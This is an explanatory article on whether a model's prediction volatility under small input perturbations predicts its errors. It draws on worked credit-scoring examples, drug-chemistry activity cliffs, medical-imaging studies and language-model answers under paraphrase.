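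The result depends on the choice of bands. Suppose the analyst uses only three bands, and the middle one, from $40,000 to $60,000, holds 65% of the volatile applicants and 35% of the others. The PSI falls to about 0.40, and the description becomes too vague to be much use. Very narrow bands may hold very few observations, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) warn in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* that sampling noise can then produce a high value.

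They also prove that the PSI has the same formula as the "information value", which credit analysts use to judge how well an input separates borrowers who default from those who repay. Ranking inputs by PSI here therefore ranks them by how well each one separates volatile cases from steady ones. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual thresholds, which treat a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. These thresholds are a poor guide here because they are meant for changes in a population over time and ignore the number of cases.

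That omission matters when the volatile group is small. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated samples from a population that had not changed. With ten bands, the PSI still reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples of 50 cases, and in under 1% of samples of 100. The average PSI produced by chance is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases, so it would be about 0.02 for the bank's 500 volatile applicants but 0.18 for a lender with only 50. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that adapts easily to this problem. The analyst draws 500 applicants at random, calculates their PSI against the rest, repeats this a few thousand times, and checks whether the volatile group's PSI exceeds 95% of the random values.

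The other method is to fit a small decision tree that predicts each case's rPPV from its inputs. The fitting program tries splitting the cases at every value of every input, keeps the split that leaves the least variation in rPPV within the two groups, and then splits those groups in the same way. Each final group has a description, such as "income from $48,000 to $51,000 and less than two years at the current address", and an average rPPV. The tree uses every case's rPPV, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which cases count as highly volatile. It can also find regions that depend on two inputs at once, which the PSI can't do because it examines one input at a time.

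However, a shallow tree can miss a narrow band like Ben's. Suppose 50% of applicants earn less than the band, 5% fall inside it and 45% earn more. Applicants in the band have an rPPV of 0.05 and everyone else has 0.005. The tree needs two divisions to isolate the band, one at each edge. The best first division removes only about 5% of the variation in rPPV, because it leaves the band mixed with everyone on one side. The second removes the remaining 95%. A program set to stop when a division removes little variation would never make the second one, so both searches are worth running.

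### Plotting one input at a time

After a search picks out an input, Prakash R and colleagues perturb only that input and plot each case's rPPV against the input's value. For the bank's model, the plot would show high rPPVs clustered around $49,000 to $50,000 and low ones elsewhere.

They then compare this with a partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's average prediction varies with one input. To draw it for income, the analyst gives every applicant the same income, averages the scores, and repeats this for a range of incomes. Volatility is naturally high where the curve is steep. If the steepness is expected or reasonable, they attribute the volatility to appropriate sensitivity rather than a lack of robustness.

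This check is limited because the curve describes the model, not the borrowers. A jump caused by overfitting looks just as steep as a real one, so someone still has to judge whether the jump is reasonable. Averaging can also hide a volatile region. If Ben's ridge affects only the one applicant in ten who has moved house recently, a 0.09 rise in their scores appears as a 0.009 rise in the average.

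Another check counts monotonicity violations. Over a small enough range, a prediction should usually move in one direction as an input rises, so frequent reversals suggest that the model has fitted noise. Prakash R and colleagues expect zero or one violation from a robust model, and they treat high volatility with no violations as sensitivity. They describe the count as the number of changes in the second derivative, which measures curvature. That definition could count a violation when a score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though it never reverses. Counting changes of direction would fit the stated purpose better.

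Even so, the reversal count can't distinguish real jumps from false ones. Near $50,000, Ben's score rises from 0.14 to 0.23 and falls back to 0.14 as income increases. That is only one reversal, so his overfitted ridge would pass. A single false step would also pass, because it has no reversals. Real relationships can reverse too, for instance if the youngest and oldest borrowers both default more often than those in between.

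Perturbing one input at a time also misses jumps that need two inputs to move together. *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods* (Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called MUCE. It moves one input in small steps through a chosen range. At each step it nudges the other inputs up and down, keeps the combinations that give the highest and lowest predictions, and continues the search from those. This gives two curves, and the gap between them shows how far the prediction can move. In one synthetic example with two inputs, moving either input alone never changed the predicted class. The paper's stability index, one minus the range of predictions, was 1.00 for one input and 0.84 for the other. But raising one by 0.22 and lowering the other by 0.19 brought the case close to the opposite class, and MUCE detected a sharp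 change.

MUCE follows the best combination found so far, so it may miss a better one elsewhere. It can also create unrealistic cases when inputs are correlated. Ruiz-España and colleagues demonstrate their indices on selected cases but do not test whether errors are more common among cases with poor index values.

The textbook chapter *Local-diagnostics Plots* uses real cases as neighbours instead of invented copies. A local-stability plot has a curve for the case and each of its neighbours, showing how the prediction would change with one input. If the curves lie close together, predictions are stable in that area. A local-fidelity plot compares the model's errors on the neighbours with its errors on all other cases, so it requires known outcomes. In an example on apartment prices, errors across the whole dataset were centred on zero, but those for 25 similar apartments were centred on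 about 500, so the model was pricing that kind of apartment too low.

The chapter's examples from the Titanic data show why an analyst might want both plots. For one passenger, the curves were far apart, but the errors on his neighbours fell on both sides of zero, so the model had no clear bias there. For another, the curves were close together, but the errors leaned to one side. The chapter describes these plots as mainly suitable for exploration because they don't objectively measure how well the model fits.

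### The Taiwan credit study

Prakash R and colleagues tested their methods on models that predict which Taiwanese credit card customers will default. They compared a generalised linear model, a neural network and a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The volatility figures below are average rPPVs with 100 copies per customer and a 5% budget for numeric inputs. Fixed noise is the same size for every customer, while adaptive noise is smaller where customers are densely packed.

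| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC | Volatility, fixed noise | Volatility, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| Boosted trees | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

The boosted-tree model was the most accurate on test data and also the most volatile. It remained the most accurate on perturbed data, although its accuracy fell more sharply than the linear model's. A bank that picked the least volatile model would therefore have ended up with the least accurate of the three. Perturbing categorical inputs such as education as well changed the volatility ranking. The neural network became the most volatile, because it relied on those inputs more heavily.

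The scale of these averages is unclear. The paper describes the prediction for a yes-or-no outcome as a probability, but the averages look too large for that. About 22% of customers defaulted, and a rise of 0.42 in probability would take a score of 0.22 to 0.64, which is a lot for small perturbations. A rise of 0.42 in log-odds would take it only to 0.30. That is more believable, particularly since inputs such as repayment status received extra noise so that it would survive rounding. The averages may therefore be in log-odds, and a bank shouldn't use 0.42 as a benchmark for changes in probability.

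To find where the boosted-tree model was volatile, Prakash R and colleagues used a smaller budget of 2% and compared the most volatile 10% of customers with the rest. With fixed noise, both the PSI and the diagnostic tree identified the latest bill (PSI 1.51) as the apparent main source of volatility, but with adaptive noise, both identified the latest repayment status. The other five bills also had high PSIs, between 1.0 and 1.3, but bills from successive months are highly correlated, so these values could all reflect one problem.

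Several repayment variables had an infinite PSI. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' shares in each band, so a single band that is empty in only one group makes the result infinite. For the oldest repayment status, that band was a code that applied to 0.02% of the steadier customers (one person, judging by the other percentages) and none of the volatile ones. Without that band, the PSI is 0.85. Merging rare codes before the calculation would avoid the problem.

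Perturbing one input at a time confirmed that the latest bill was a major source of volatility. The boosted-tree model's partial dependence curve was jagged and reversed direction several times. The neural network's curve had a similar overall shape but was smoother, which suggests that the boosted-tree model's extra bumps were unnecessary. For one of the monthly payment amounts, the curve had a sharp transition, and customers near it had high volatility and many reversals. Prakash R and colleagues attributed this partly to real sensitivity and partly to poor robustness. They still preferred the boosted-tree model overall and suggested adding constraints to reduce the reversals.

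The linear model provides a control that the paper doesn't discuss. Its most volatile customers differed from the rest even more on the latest bill, with a PSI of 2.01, and overfitted bumps can't explain that because a linear model has no bumps or steps. The noise itself may be a cause. Perturbed values stay within each input's range, so customers who already have the lowest repayment code get smaller changes than those in the middle, and repayment codes are correlated with bill size. If volatility was measured in probabilities, the curve of the logistic score could also contribute. It would be wise to run any regional search on a simple model too. If the same region appears in both, at least part of the pattern probably has nothing to do with the complex model's flaws.

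### Real jumps in the outcome

Some regions are volatile because small differences in the input really do change the outcome. Activity cliffs, a well-studied example from drug chemistry, are pairs of very similar molecules with very different effects. Under the typical definition used in *GraphCliff* (2025), the two molecules score above 0.9 on at least one of three measures of structural similarity and differ in potency by a factor of ten or more. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) report in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* that replacing a single atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of a thousand. The new atom may, for example, make the molecule collide with part of the target protein.

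These cliffs are common in the standard test data. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) found that all 24 methods it tested had trouble with them, across data on 30 drug targets. *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2023) fixed a bug in how the data had been split and reached the same conclusions. In the corrected data, 25% of the molecules tested against one target and 48% of those tested against another belonged to a cliff.

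Error is higher around cliffs, but volatility is not necessarily the cause. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana explain that models fail when they smooth over the cliff. Correct predictions are volatile at a cliff, so a model that has missed the cliff will be steady there and wrong. In their tests, even the best method had a root mean square error of 0.762 on cliff molecules, compared with 0.677 on the whole test set for a model with an ordinary training objective.

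A lack of similar training examples isn't the only reason for such errors. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the difficult molecules still had fairly similar neighbours in the training data. Error was at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs than in smoother ones. But they defined cliffs much more loosely. The paired molecules had an average similarity of only about 0.04 to 0.11, where identical structures score 1, so this result is weak evidence about nearly identical molecules. When they gave cliff molecules more weight in training, the difference in error narrowed by up to 30% on one dataset.

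A bank can test whether a jump in predicted risk is real by comparing default rates on either side of it. Suppose that, among borrowers the bank approved before it used this model, 23% of those who earned just under $50,000 defaulted, compared with 14% of those who earned just over. With 400 borrowers on each side, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 14 percentage points, which is good evidence of a real difference. With 50 on each side, it runs from −6 to 24 points, which is too wide to show whether there is a difference. A plausible explanation for the jump also helps. A guarantee scheme that starts at $50,000 would make everybody below that income riskier than those above it, but Ben's model predicts higher risk only between $49,000 and $49,800, and no plausible lending rule applies only to that band.

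If the jump is real, the bank should leave it in the model, because smoothing it would make predictions worse on both sides. The bank needs accurate income figures for applicants near the line, since a small mistake puts them on the wrong side.

### Overfitting and the steps of a tree model

Ben's ridge looks more like overfitting. Suppose the training data include 20 borrowers in his income band, each with a 14% chance of default. The chance that five or more of them defaulted, a default rate of at least 25%, is also about 14%. Among 50 bands like this, about seven would have a default rate that high by chance, and a flexible model could learn all of them.

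Ruiz-España and colleagues show how a model can go wrong where data is sparse. Their model correctly classified one synthetic case near the boundary between two classes. When they moved one input by up to 5% of its range, the predicted probability varied between 0.1 and 0.9. In one direction, the case entered an area with few training examples, where the model predicted the wrong class. The model had a perfect AUC on its test data, so the problem could not be seen from the AUC alone.

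The simplest test for overfitting is to count the training cases in the region. A better test, for a bank that can retrain the model, is to split the training data randomly in half, train a model on each half, and check whether the ridge appears in both models. Each borrower is in only one half, so a ridge caused by a few unlucky defaults should appear in only one model. A bank that buys its model can't do this, but it can check how many of its own past borrowers fall in the region and whether they repaid.

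Several changes to training can remove the ridge. The bank could require every split in a tree to leave at least 200 borrowers on each side, so that 20 people alone can't produce a ridge. It could also add a monotonicity constraint, which here would prevent the predicted risk from rising as income rises. Ben's score breaks that rule at $49,000, where it rises from 0.14 to 0.23. The constraint is suitable only if actual risk never rises with income.

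Tree models can also be volatile without having learned anything false. Their scores change only at splits, so their predictions form a staircase even if the real risk changes smoothly. Suppose the chance of default falls by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, but the model's prediction drops by 0.03 every $3,000. If an applicant's income is exactly at the edge of a step, half the copies perturbed with $500 noise land on the other side, and the rPPV is 0.021. In the middle of a step, the rPPV is under 0.002.

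Volatility points to larger errors here, since the score is off by 0.015 at the edge of the step and right in the middle. But the error never exceeds half the step's height, so it matters only for applicants close to the cutoff. To recognise this cause, the analyst can plot the score at closely spaced incomes for several applicants. Flat stretches separated by jumps at the same incomes for every applicant indicate steps. Comparing the plot with that of a smooth model of similar accuracy shows whether the steps follow a gradual trend.

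A monotonicity constraint won't help, because predictions can fall in steps without reversing. It is better to average the scores the bank has already calculated for the perturbed copies. For an applicant at the edge between 0.17 and 0.14, the average is 0.155, which is the correct probability in this example. Averaging would also blur a real jump, so the bank should first check that there isn't one.

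### Inputs recorded with error

Even a perfect model can give the wrong score if somebody records the input incorrectly. Write *x* for the recorded input and *t* for its true value, with *f* for the model's score and *p* for the true probability, as before. The error in the score then has two parts:

*f*(*x*) − *p*(*t*) = [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)] + [*f*(*t*) − *p*(*t*)].

Volatility can directly measure the typical size of the first bracket, which is the change in the score caused by the recording error. It gives only indirect evidence about the second bracket, which is the model's own error. If payslips vary around true income with a standard deviation of $500, then perturbing the recorded income by that amount imitates the recording error. Ben's rPPV of 0.051 therefore estimates how far his score is likely to be off because of his payslip, while Carla's rPPV is only 0.005. This works only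 if the radius matches the real recording error. Ruiz-España and colleagues suggest something similar for sensors, where the known measurement error can set the range.

du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case from credit scoring. A scorecard treats customers with more than two credit enquiries in the past two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a check on everyone for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to every file. People who had two enquiries now have three, so they count as high risk although nothing about them has changed. An analyst who had added one enquiry to each file would have found the affected customers in advance. But this error moves everyone in the same direction, so random noise that averages zero would be a poor imitation of it.

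Another difficulty is that extreme readings, such as high blood pressure readings, are partly luck. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose usual pressure is 140 or higher. Its patients average 125, with a standard deviation of 16 between patients, and a single reading varies around a patient's usual pressure with a standard deviation of 8. One patient has a reading of 145. If an analyst makes copies of that reading and adds noise of that size, about 27% of them fall below 140. However, more patients have a usual pressure below 145 than above it, so her reading is more likely to be too high than too low. A bell-curve model that accounts for this gives 141 as the best estimate of her usual pressure and a 44% chance that it is below 140, so the 27% flip rate considerably understates the risk of treating her unnecessarily.

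This correction is negligible for the bank because incomes vary far more between applicants than between one applicant's payslips. The clinic could include it in the noise by centring the copies on 141 and reducing the standard deviation slightly, to about 7.2.

Measuring the same thing again tests for this cause. If a second payslip or reading often differs by enough to move the score, recording error is part of the problem. The remedy is better measurement rather than retraining the model. For example, if four readings for the patient average 145, the chance that her usual pressure is below 140 falls from 44% to 16%. A reviewer's job is also clearest for this cause, because a phone call to Ben's employer might settle the matter.

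### Checking a region against new outcomes

A region with high volatility may still have an ordinary error rate. The analyst has to measure that rate on cases with known outcomes that were not in the training data, because the model has already fitted the training outcomes. In the Taiwan study, the boosted-tree model had an AUC of 0.813 on its training data but 0.778 on test data, and the difference could well be larger in an overfitted region.

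Test data that the analyst has already searched can also mislead. A search based only on volatility doesn't use outcomes, so it can't select regions because they happened to have many errors. But the analyst can introduce this bias by reporting only the candidate region with the highest error rate. If there are 40 candidate regions with 100 cases each, and the true error rate is 5% everywhere, there is a 68% chance that at least one region will show 10% or more. Adjusting a region's boundaries to include a few more errors also inflates its error rate.

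The solution is to settle the region's definition before counting errors among new cases. Suppose the bank collects 400 new cases from its chosen region and finds 36 errors. The error rate is 9%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 12%, while the rate elsewhere is 5%. The whole interval lies above 5%, so the region probably has a higher error rate. With 9 errors in 100 cases, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from just under 5% to 16%, and the bank couldn't be confident that the rates differ.

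New outcomes are hardest to get at the top of Ben's ridge. The model scores applicants there at 0.23 and the bank refuses them, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. To find out, it would have to approve some of them. If it approved 200 and the scores are right, about 46 would default, and the bank would be about $37,500 worse off than if it had refused them. If the ridge is false and their real risk is 14%, about 28 would default, and the bank would be $75,000 better off.

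## Testing whether volatility predicts errors

To find out whether its volatile decisions are wrong more often than its steady ones, a bank has to compare volatility with known outcomes in held-out cases, which nobody used to train the model or choose the radius. It also needs another signal to compare volatility against, and the margin is the obvious choice because it takes no extra queries to calculate. If the cases with the smallest margins already include most of the errors, measuring volatility may not be worth the extra queries.

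### Ranking ten cases

Suppose that, as an experiment, the bank lends to ten applicants regardless of their scores, so that it learns how all ten loans turn out, and records what the model would have decided. A decision is wrong if the model would have approved somebody who defaulted or refused somebody who repaid. The cutoff is 0.20, and volatility is measured by the rPPV.

| Applicant | Score | Margin | Volatility | Model's decision | Outcome | Result |
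|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.002 | Approve | Repaid | Right |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.004 | Approve | Repaid | Right |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.040 | Approve | Repaid | Right |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.006 | Approve | Repaid | Right |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.051 | Approve | Defaulted | Wrong |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.012 | Approve | Repaid | Right |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Refuse | Repaid | Wrong |
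| 8 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.010 | Refuse | Repaid | Wrong |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.060 | Refuse | Defaulted | Right |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.020 | Refuse | Defaulted | Right |

The three most volatile cases are applicants 9, 5 and 3. Of these, only applicant 5's decision was wrong, so flagging all three leaves 2 errors among the other 7 cases. The three cases with the smallest margins are applicants 7, 6 and 8, and flagging them instead leaves 1 error among the other 7. Flagging three applicants at random would leave 2.1 errors on average, so volatility does barely better than chance here.

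The comparison is fair because both rules flag three cases, so both have 70% coverage. A rule that flags more cases will usually leave fewer errors, whatever signal it uses. The analyst repeats the calculation at every level of coverage and plots the results as an error–coverage curve to avoid judging the signals at a single arbitrary point.

| Coverage | Error rate, most volatile flagged first | Error rate, smallest margin flagged first |
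|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |

A useful signal gives a curve that falls as coverage falls. For a useless signal, the curve stays roughly flat.

The error AUC summarises the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 means the signal is no better than chance. Three wrong decisions and seven right ones give 21 pairs. Volatility ranks 13 of them correctly, for an error AUC of 0.62, and the margin ranks 19 correctly, for 0.90.

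The margin looks like the clear winner, but the result depends on counting every error equally. A wrong approval costs this bank $5,000 and a wrong refusal costs it $1,250. Flagging the most volatile cases leaves two wrong refusals, which cost $2,500 together, while flagging the smallest margins leaves one wrong approval, which costs $5,000. By money lost, volatility wins. A bank whose errors differ this much in cost should plot average loss against coverage as well as the error rate. It should also add a rival that takes costs into account, the expected loss calculated from the score. (In this example, that rival flags the same three applicants as the margin.)

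Without the experiment, the bank would have refused applicants 7 to 10 and would know outcomes only for the first six. The only visible error would be the one for applicant 5, who has the highest volatility of the six but only the second-smallest margin. The bank would conclude that volatility predicts errors perfectly and that the margin does worse. That might be true for approvals, but the bank would have no evidence about refusals.

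### Getting a reliable comparison

Ten cases can't support any conclusion. The precision of a larger test depends mostly on the number of errors. If the true error AUC is about 0.65, a sample of 1,000 cases with 60 errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.73. With 10,000 cases and 600 errors, the interval shrinks to about 0.63 to 0.67.

A comparison between two signals can be more precise than the estimate for either one alone, because both are tested on the same cases. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) drew 1,000 random resamples of their patients and calculated the difference between signals within each one. A resample with many easy cases improves the results for both signals, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. They resampled whole patients, where they could identify them, because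 several X-rays of one patient are not independent evidence. A bank with several applications from the same person should likewise resample by applicant.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) point out in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that the error–coverage curve depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single model, so its curve may be lower even if its confidence score is no better at finding the errors it does make. They therefore preferred the error AUC, and measured workload as the share of right predictions that a rule flags in order to catch 80% of the wrong ones. A bank choosing between complete systems still needs the curve, because its customers are affected by the errors left after review rather than by how well the score ranks predictions.

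An analyst comparing two signals should hold the decisions fixed. This is easy to get wrong with test-time augmentation, which runs altered copies of an image through the model when it is in use. Disagreement among the outputs measures volatility, but many people also average the outputs to get a new prediction. If averaging changes some of the decisions, the curve reflects both those changes and the quality of the volatility signal. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* argues that averaging can make medical image classification worse, so averaging could make the curve look better or worse.

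The margin can compete with volatility as a predictor of errors even when the confidence scores aren't accurate probabilities. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that made identical predictions. One had confidence scores that matched its true chance of being right, while the other compressed the same scores into the range from 0.9 to 1. The second model was badly overconfident, with an average calibration error of 0.45 compared with 0.02, yet the error AUC was 0.82 for both because they ranked the cases in the same order. Overconfidence alone is therefore a weak argument for using volatility, since it can distort the ranking only if it is worse for some cases than for others.

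### Comparing cases with similar margins

Volatility can predict errors and still be redundant. The table shows a hypothetical test on 10,000 cases, where a case counts as volatile if its rPPV is above a fixed threshold.

| Margin | Volatile cases | Errors | Error rate | Steady cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,600 | 320 | 20% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Large | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% | 6,400 | 160 | 2.5% |
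| All | 3,200 | 360 | 11.3% | 6,800 | 240 | 3.5% |

Overall, the error rate is more than three times as high among volatile cases as among steady ones, but within each margin group the two error rates are equal. Volatility predicts errors only because volatile cases tend to have small margins. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would use a million queries to get information already available from the scores.

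The remedy is to sort cases into narrow bands by margin and compare volatile with steady cases inside each band. The bands have to be narrow because, in a wide one, the volatile cases may still have smaller margins than the steady ones. Approvals and refusals also need separate bands. Suppose the bank's scores are true probabilities of default. Among applicants who score 0.17, the model approves everyone and is wrong about the 17% who default. Among those who score 0.23, it refuses everyone and is wrong about the 77% who would have repaid. The margin is 0.03 in both groups. If the bank put them in one band, any signal that was higher for refused applicants would appear to predict errors.

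With many cases, a regression can run the same test without bands. The analyst splits the held-out cases in half and fits two logistic models on the first half, one predicting errors from the margin alone and the other from both the margin and volatility. The analyst then checks on the second half whether the model with volatility has the higher error AUC. Chapagai and colleagues used this design to test saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. The separate half is essential because adding a signal nearly always improves a model's fit on the cases used to fit it.

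The flip rate should face the margin in this test as well, since it already depends on the margin.

### Evidence from individual predictions and images

*Estimation of individual prediction reliability using the local sensitivity analysis* (Bosnić and Kononenko, 2008) looks for signs of error in single predictions from regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. Its method adds the case to the training set with an altered outcome, refits the model and measures how far the prediction moves. Because the method doesn't perturb the input, support for it is not direct evidence for input volatility. A bank that can only query a vendor's model could not use it, since it requires refitting. In later work, Bosnić and Kononenko found that the best reliability estimate varied with both the subject area and the type of regression model, and they looked for ways to choose one automatically.

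*Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020) applied ordinary transformations to images and combined the classifier's outputs into a confidence estimate. It reported better estimates than the leading methods of the time on a variety of datasets and classifiers. Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) found less encouraging results when they compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the baseline, which is the probability the model gives to its predicted class. Test-time augmentation was not among the nine, so the study is not direct evidence against volatility. But several of the scores that failed to beat the baseline, such as those based on ensembles, had done well in other tests of uncertainty.

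Chapagai and colleagues compared volatility under an input perturbation with the margin, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and at hospitals that didn't. They trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on other NIH patients and on patients at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions about 12 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The researchers measured volatility as the change in predicted probability between an X-ray and its mirror image, and the margin as the distance from the cutoff in log-odds.

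The main analysis used only positive findings, where an error is a false alarm. Between 47% and 66% of positive findings were false alarms, depending on the classifier and location. The margin was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of classifier and location, with an error AUC between 0.646 and 0.685. In the sixth, at Stanford, mirror-image disagreement, a measure of volatility, did negligibly better than the margin, with an error AUC of 0.616 compared with 0.607.

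The margin predicted errors best, but it was still weak at separating false alarms from true findings. An error AUC of 0.65 means that a true finding has a larger margin than a false alarm about two times in three. For one classifier in Hanoi, keeping only the half of positive findings with the largest margins reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. The margin was better at finding missed disease among negative results, with error AUCs between 0.697 and 0.842.

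Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, make the best case for perturbation. They asked which images a classifier would get wrong when rephotographed from a screen or a printed page. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images whose originals it classified correctly, applied nine types of digital corruption at two strengths, and averaged the probability of the correct class over the 18 corrupted copies. They then ranked the images by this average, treating the lowest as the riskiest. A team that rephotographed only the riskiest 20% would find the following shares of all failures under mild conditions.

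| Signal | Screen photographs | Printed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Average over 18 ordinary transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Average over 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |

Reviewing a random 20% of decisions would find 20% of the errors, so confidence alone is already useful. Using the corrupted copies improves on confidence alone by 9 percentage points in both settings.

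The winning signal, an image's average score under corruption, equals the original confidence minus the average drop. It therefore combines the level of the score with a measure of volatility. Ranking by the drop alone gave an error AUC 0.086 lower for screens and 0.020 lower for prints. With a 10% budget on printed photographs, however, both the drop and the share of copies that kept the correct class found more failures than the average did. Adding the original confidence to the average in a logistic model changed the error AUC by at most 0.01.

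Wei and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the averages predicted errors only because some kinds of object are harder to recognise. When they swapped averages between images of the same class, the error AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from about 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, so most of the information was specific to the image.

This result addresses a narrower problem than the bank's. Every ranked image was initially classified correctly, and an error meant that the classifier failed on a new photograph of it. The bank's equivalent would be to predict which correct decisions would become wrong with next month's payslip. Volatility is well suited to that task because both the perturbation and the failure involve a change in the recorded input. The experiment doesn't show whether the average under corruption would identify images that a classifier got wrong the first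 time.

### When low recall is not a high error rate

A study can report that unstable cases are dangerous without giving a good reason to review them. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated chest X-rays by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction and measured how far each rotation moved the image's embedding in RAD-DINO, a network pre-trained on chest X-rays. This measures the representation's sensitivity, which may differ from the volatility of a classifier's prediction, particularly for the two classifiers in the study that were built on other networks. They then divided 42,918 test images into four groups, from most to least stable.

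Recall is the share of diseased patients whose disease the model detects. In the least stable group, recall was 0.25 to 0.30 lower than in the more stable groups, even though the model's average confidence was highest there. Recall stayed lower after Shu and colleagues matched the groups for how common each disease was. They concluded that instability can be used to find errors that are not apparent from the model's confidence, and suggested flagging the least stable images for review or using a different cutoff for them.

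The published figures for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) point to a different conclusion about review. In the least stable group, the classifier built on RAD-DINO had an average confidence of 0.781 on images with an effusion, 0.915 on images without one and 0.906 overall. The overall average is so close to 0.915 that few of the images can have shown an effusion. Combining these figures with those for the other two classifiers puts the share between 6% and 7%. The same calculation gives about 25% for the second least stable group. These shares, together with the published recall and precision (the fraction of positive predictions that are right), give approximate error rates.

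| | Second least stable group | Least stable group |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show an effusion | 25% | 6.5% |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Missed effusions per 1,000 images | 50 | 25 |
| All errors per 1,000 images | 200 | 60 |

The least stable group has worse recall but far fewer errors. A radiologist who checked 1,000 of its images would find about half as many missed effusions as in the next group. Low recall matters greatly to a patient with the disease, but the number of missed cases a reviewer finds also depends on how many patients have it. Patients in this group were on average 11 years younger than those in the most stable group, which is another sign that the groups contain different kinds of patient.

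The second suggestion, a different cutoff, is more promising. The classifier was better at ranking diseased images above healthy ones in the least stable group than in any other, so the cutoff of 0.5 was probably too high. Lowering it for these images would catch more disease without necessarily sending all of them to a radiologist. To justify reviewing unstable images, Shu and colleagues would need to compare an error–coverage curve for instability with one for confidence.

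### Answers that change under paraphrase

Volatility predicts a language model's errors if answers that change when someone rewords the question are wrong more often than answers that stay the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often answers change by giving a range of models multiple-choice questions in six versions, the original and five paraphrases. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of the questions.

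If a question has only one correct answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them must be wrong, though not necessarily the answer to the original question.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. When a model answered a question correctly, its answer often flipped when the question was paraphrased. They reasonably conclude that a correct answer to one prompt is often a poor indicator of reliability. But for a company deciding which answers to review, each of these flips is a false alarm, because the original answer was right. A high flip rate among right answers makes paraphrasing worse at detecting errors unless wrong answers flip even more often.

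Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one paraphrase of a question correctly. This suggests that many wrong answers also change when a question is reworded. To measure how useful the signal is, an analyst needs the flip rates for both correct and wrong answers from the same set of questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with these results.

| | Answer changes under paraphrase | Answer stays the same | Total |
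|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 110 | 680 | 790 |
| Wrong at first | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Here 43% of wrong answers change, compared with 14% of right ones, so volatility helps predict errors. If only 14% of the wrong answers had changed, flagging would have been no better than picking questions at random. Flagging the 200 answers that change leaves an error rate of 15% among the rest, down from 21% overall. But it misses 120 of the 210 errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

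*Too Consistent to Detect*, a 2025 study of language models, sampled 15 answers to the same question, with some randomness in how the model chose its words. It counted an error as self-consistent only if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the model's standard wrong answer. Because the question stayed the same, this method measures randomness in the output rather than volatility. A wrong answer could stay the same across all 15 samples and still change when someone rewords the question. An analyst testing paraphrases should therefore separately count the errors that stay the same across paraphrases. In the table above, that count is 120 out of 210, or 57%.

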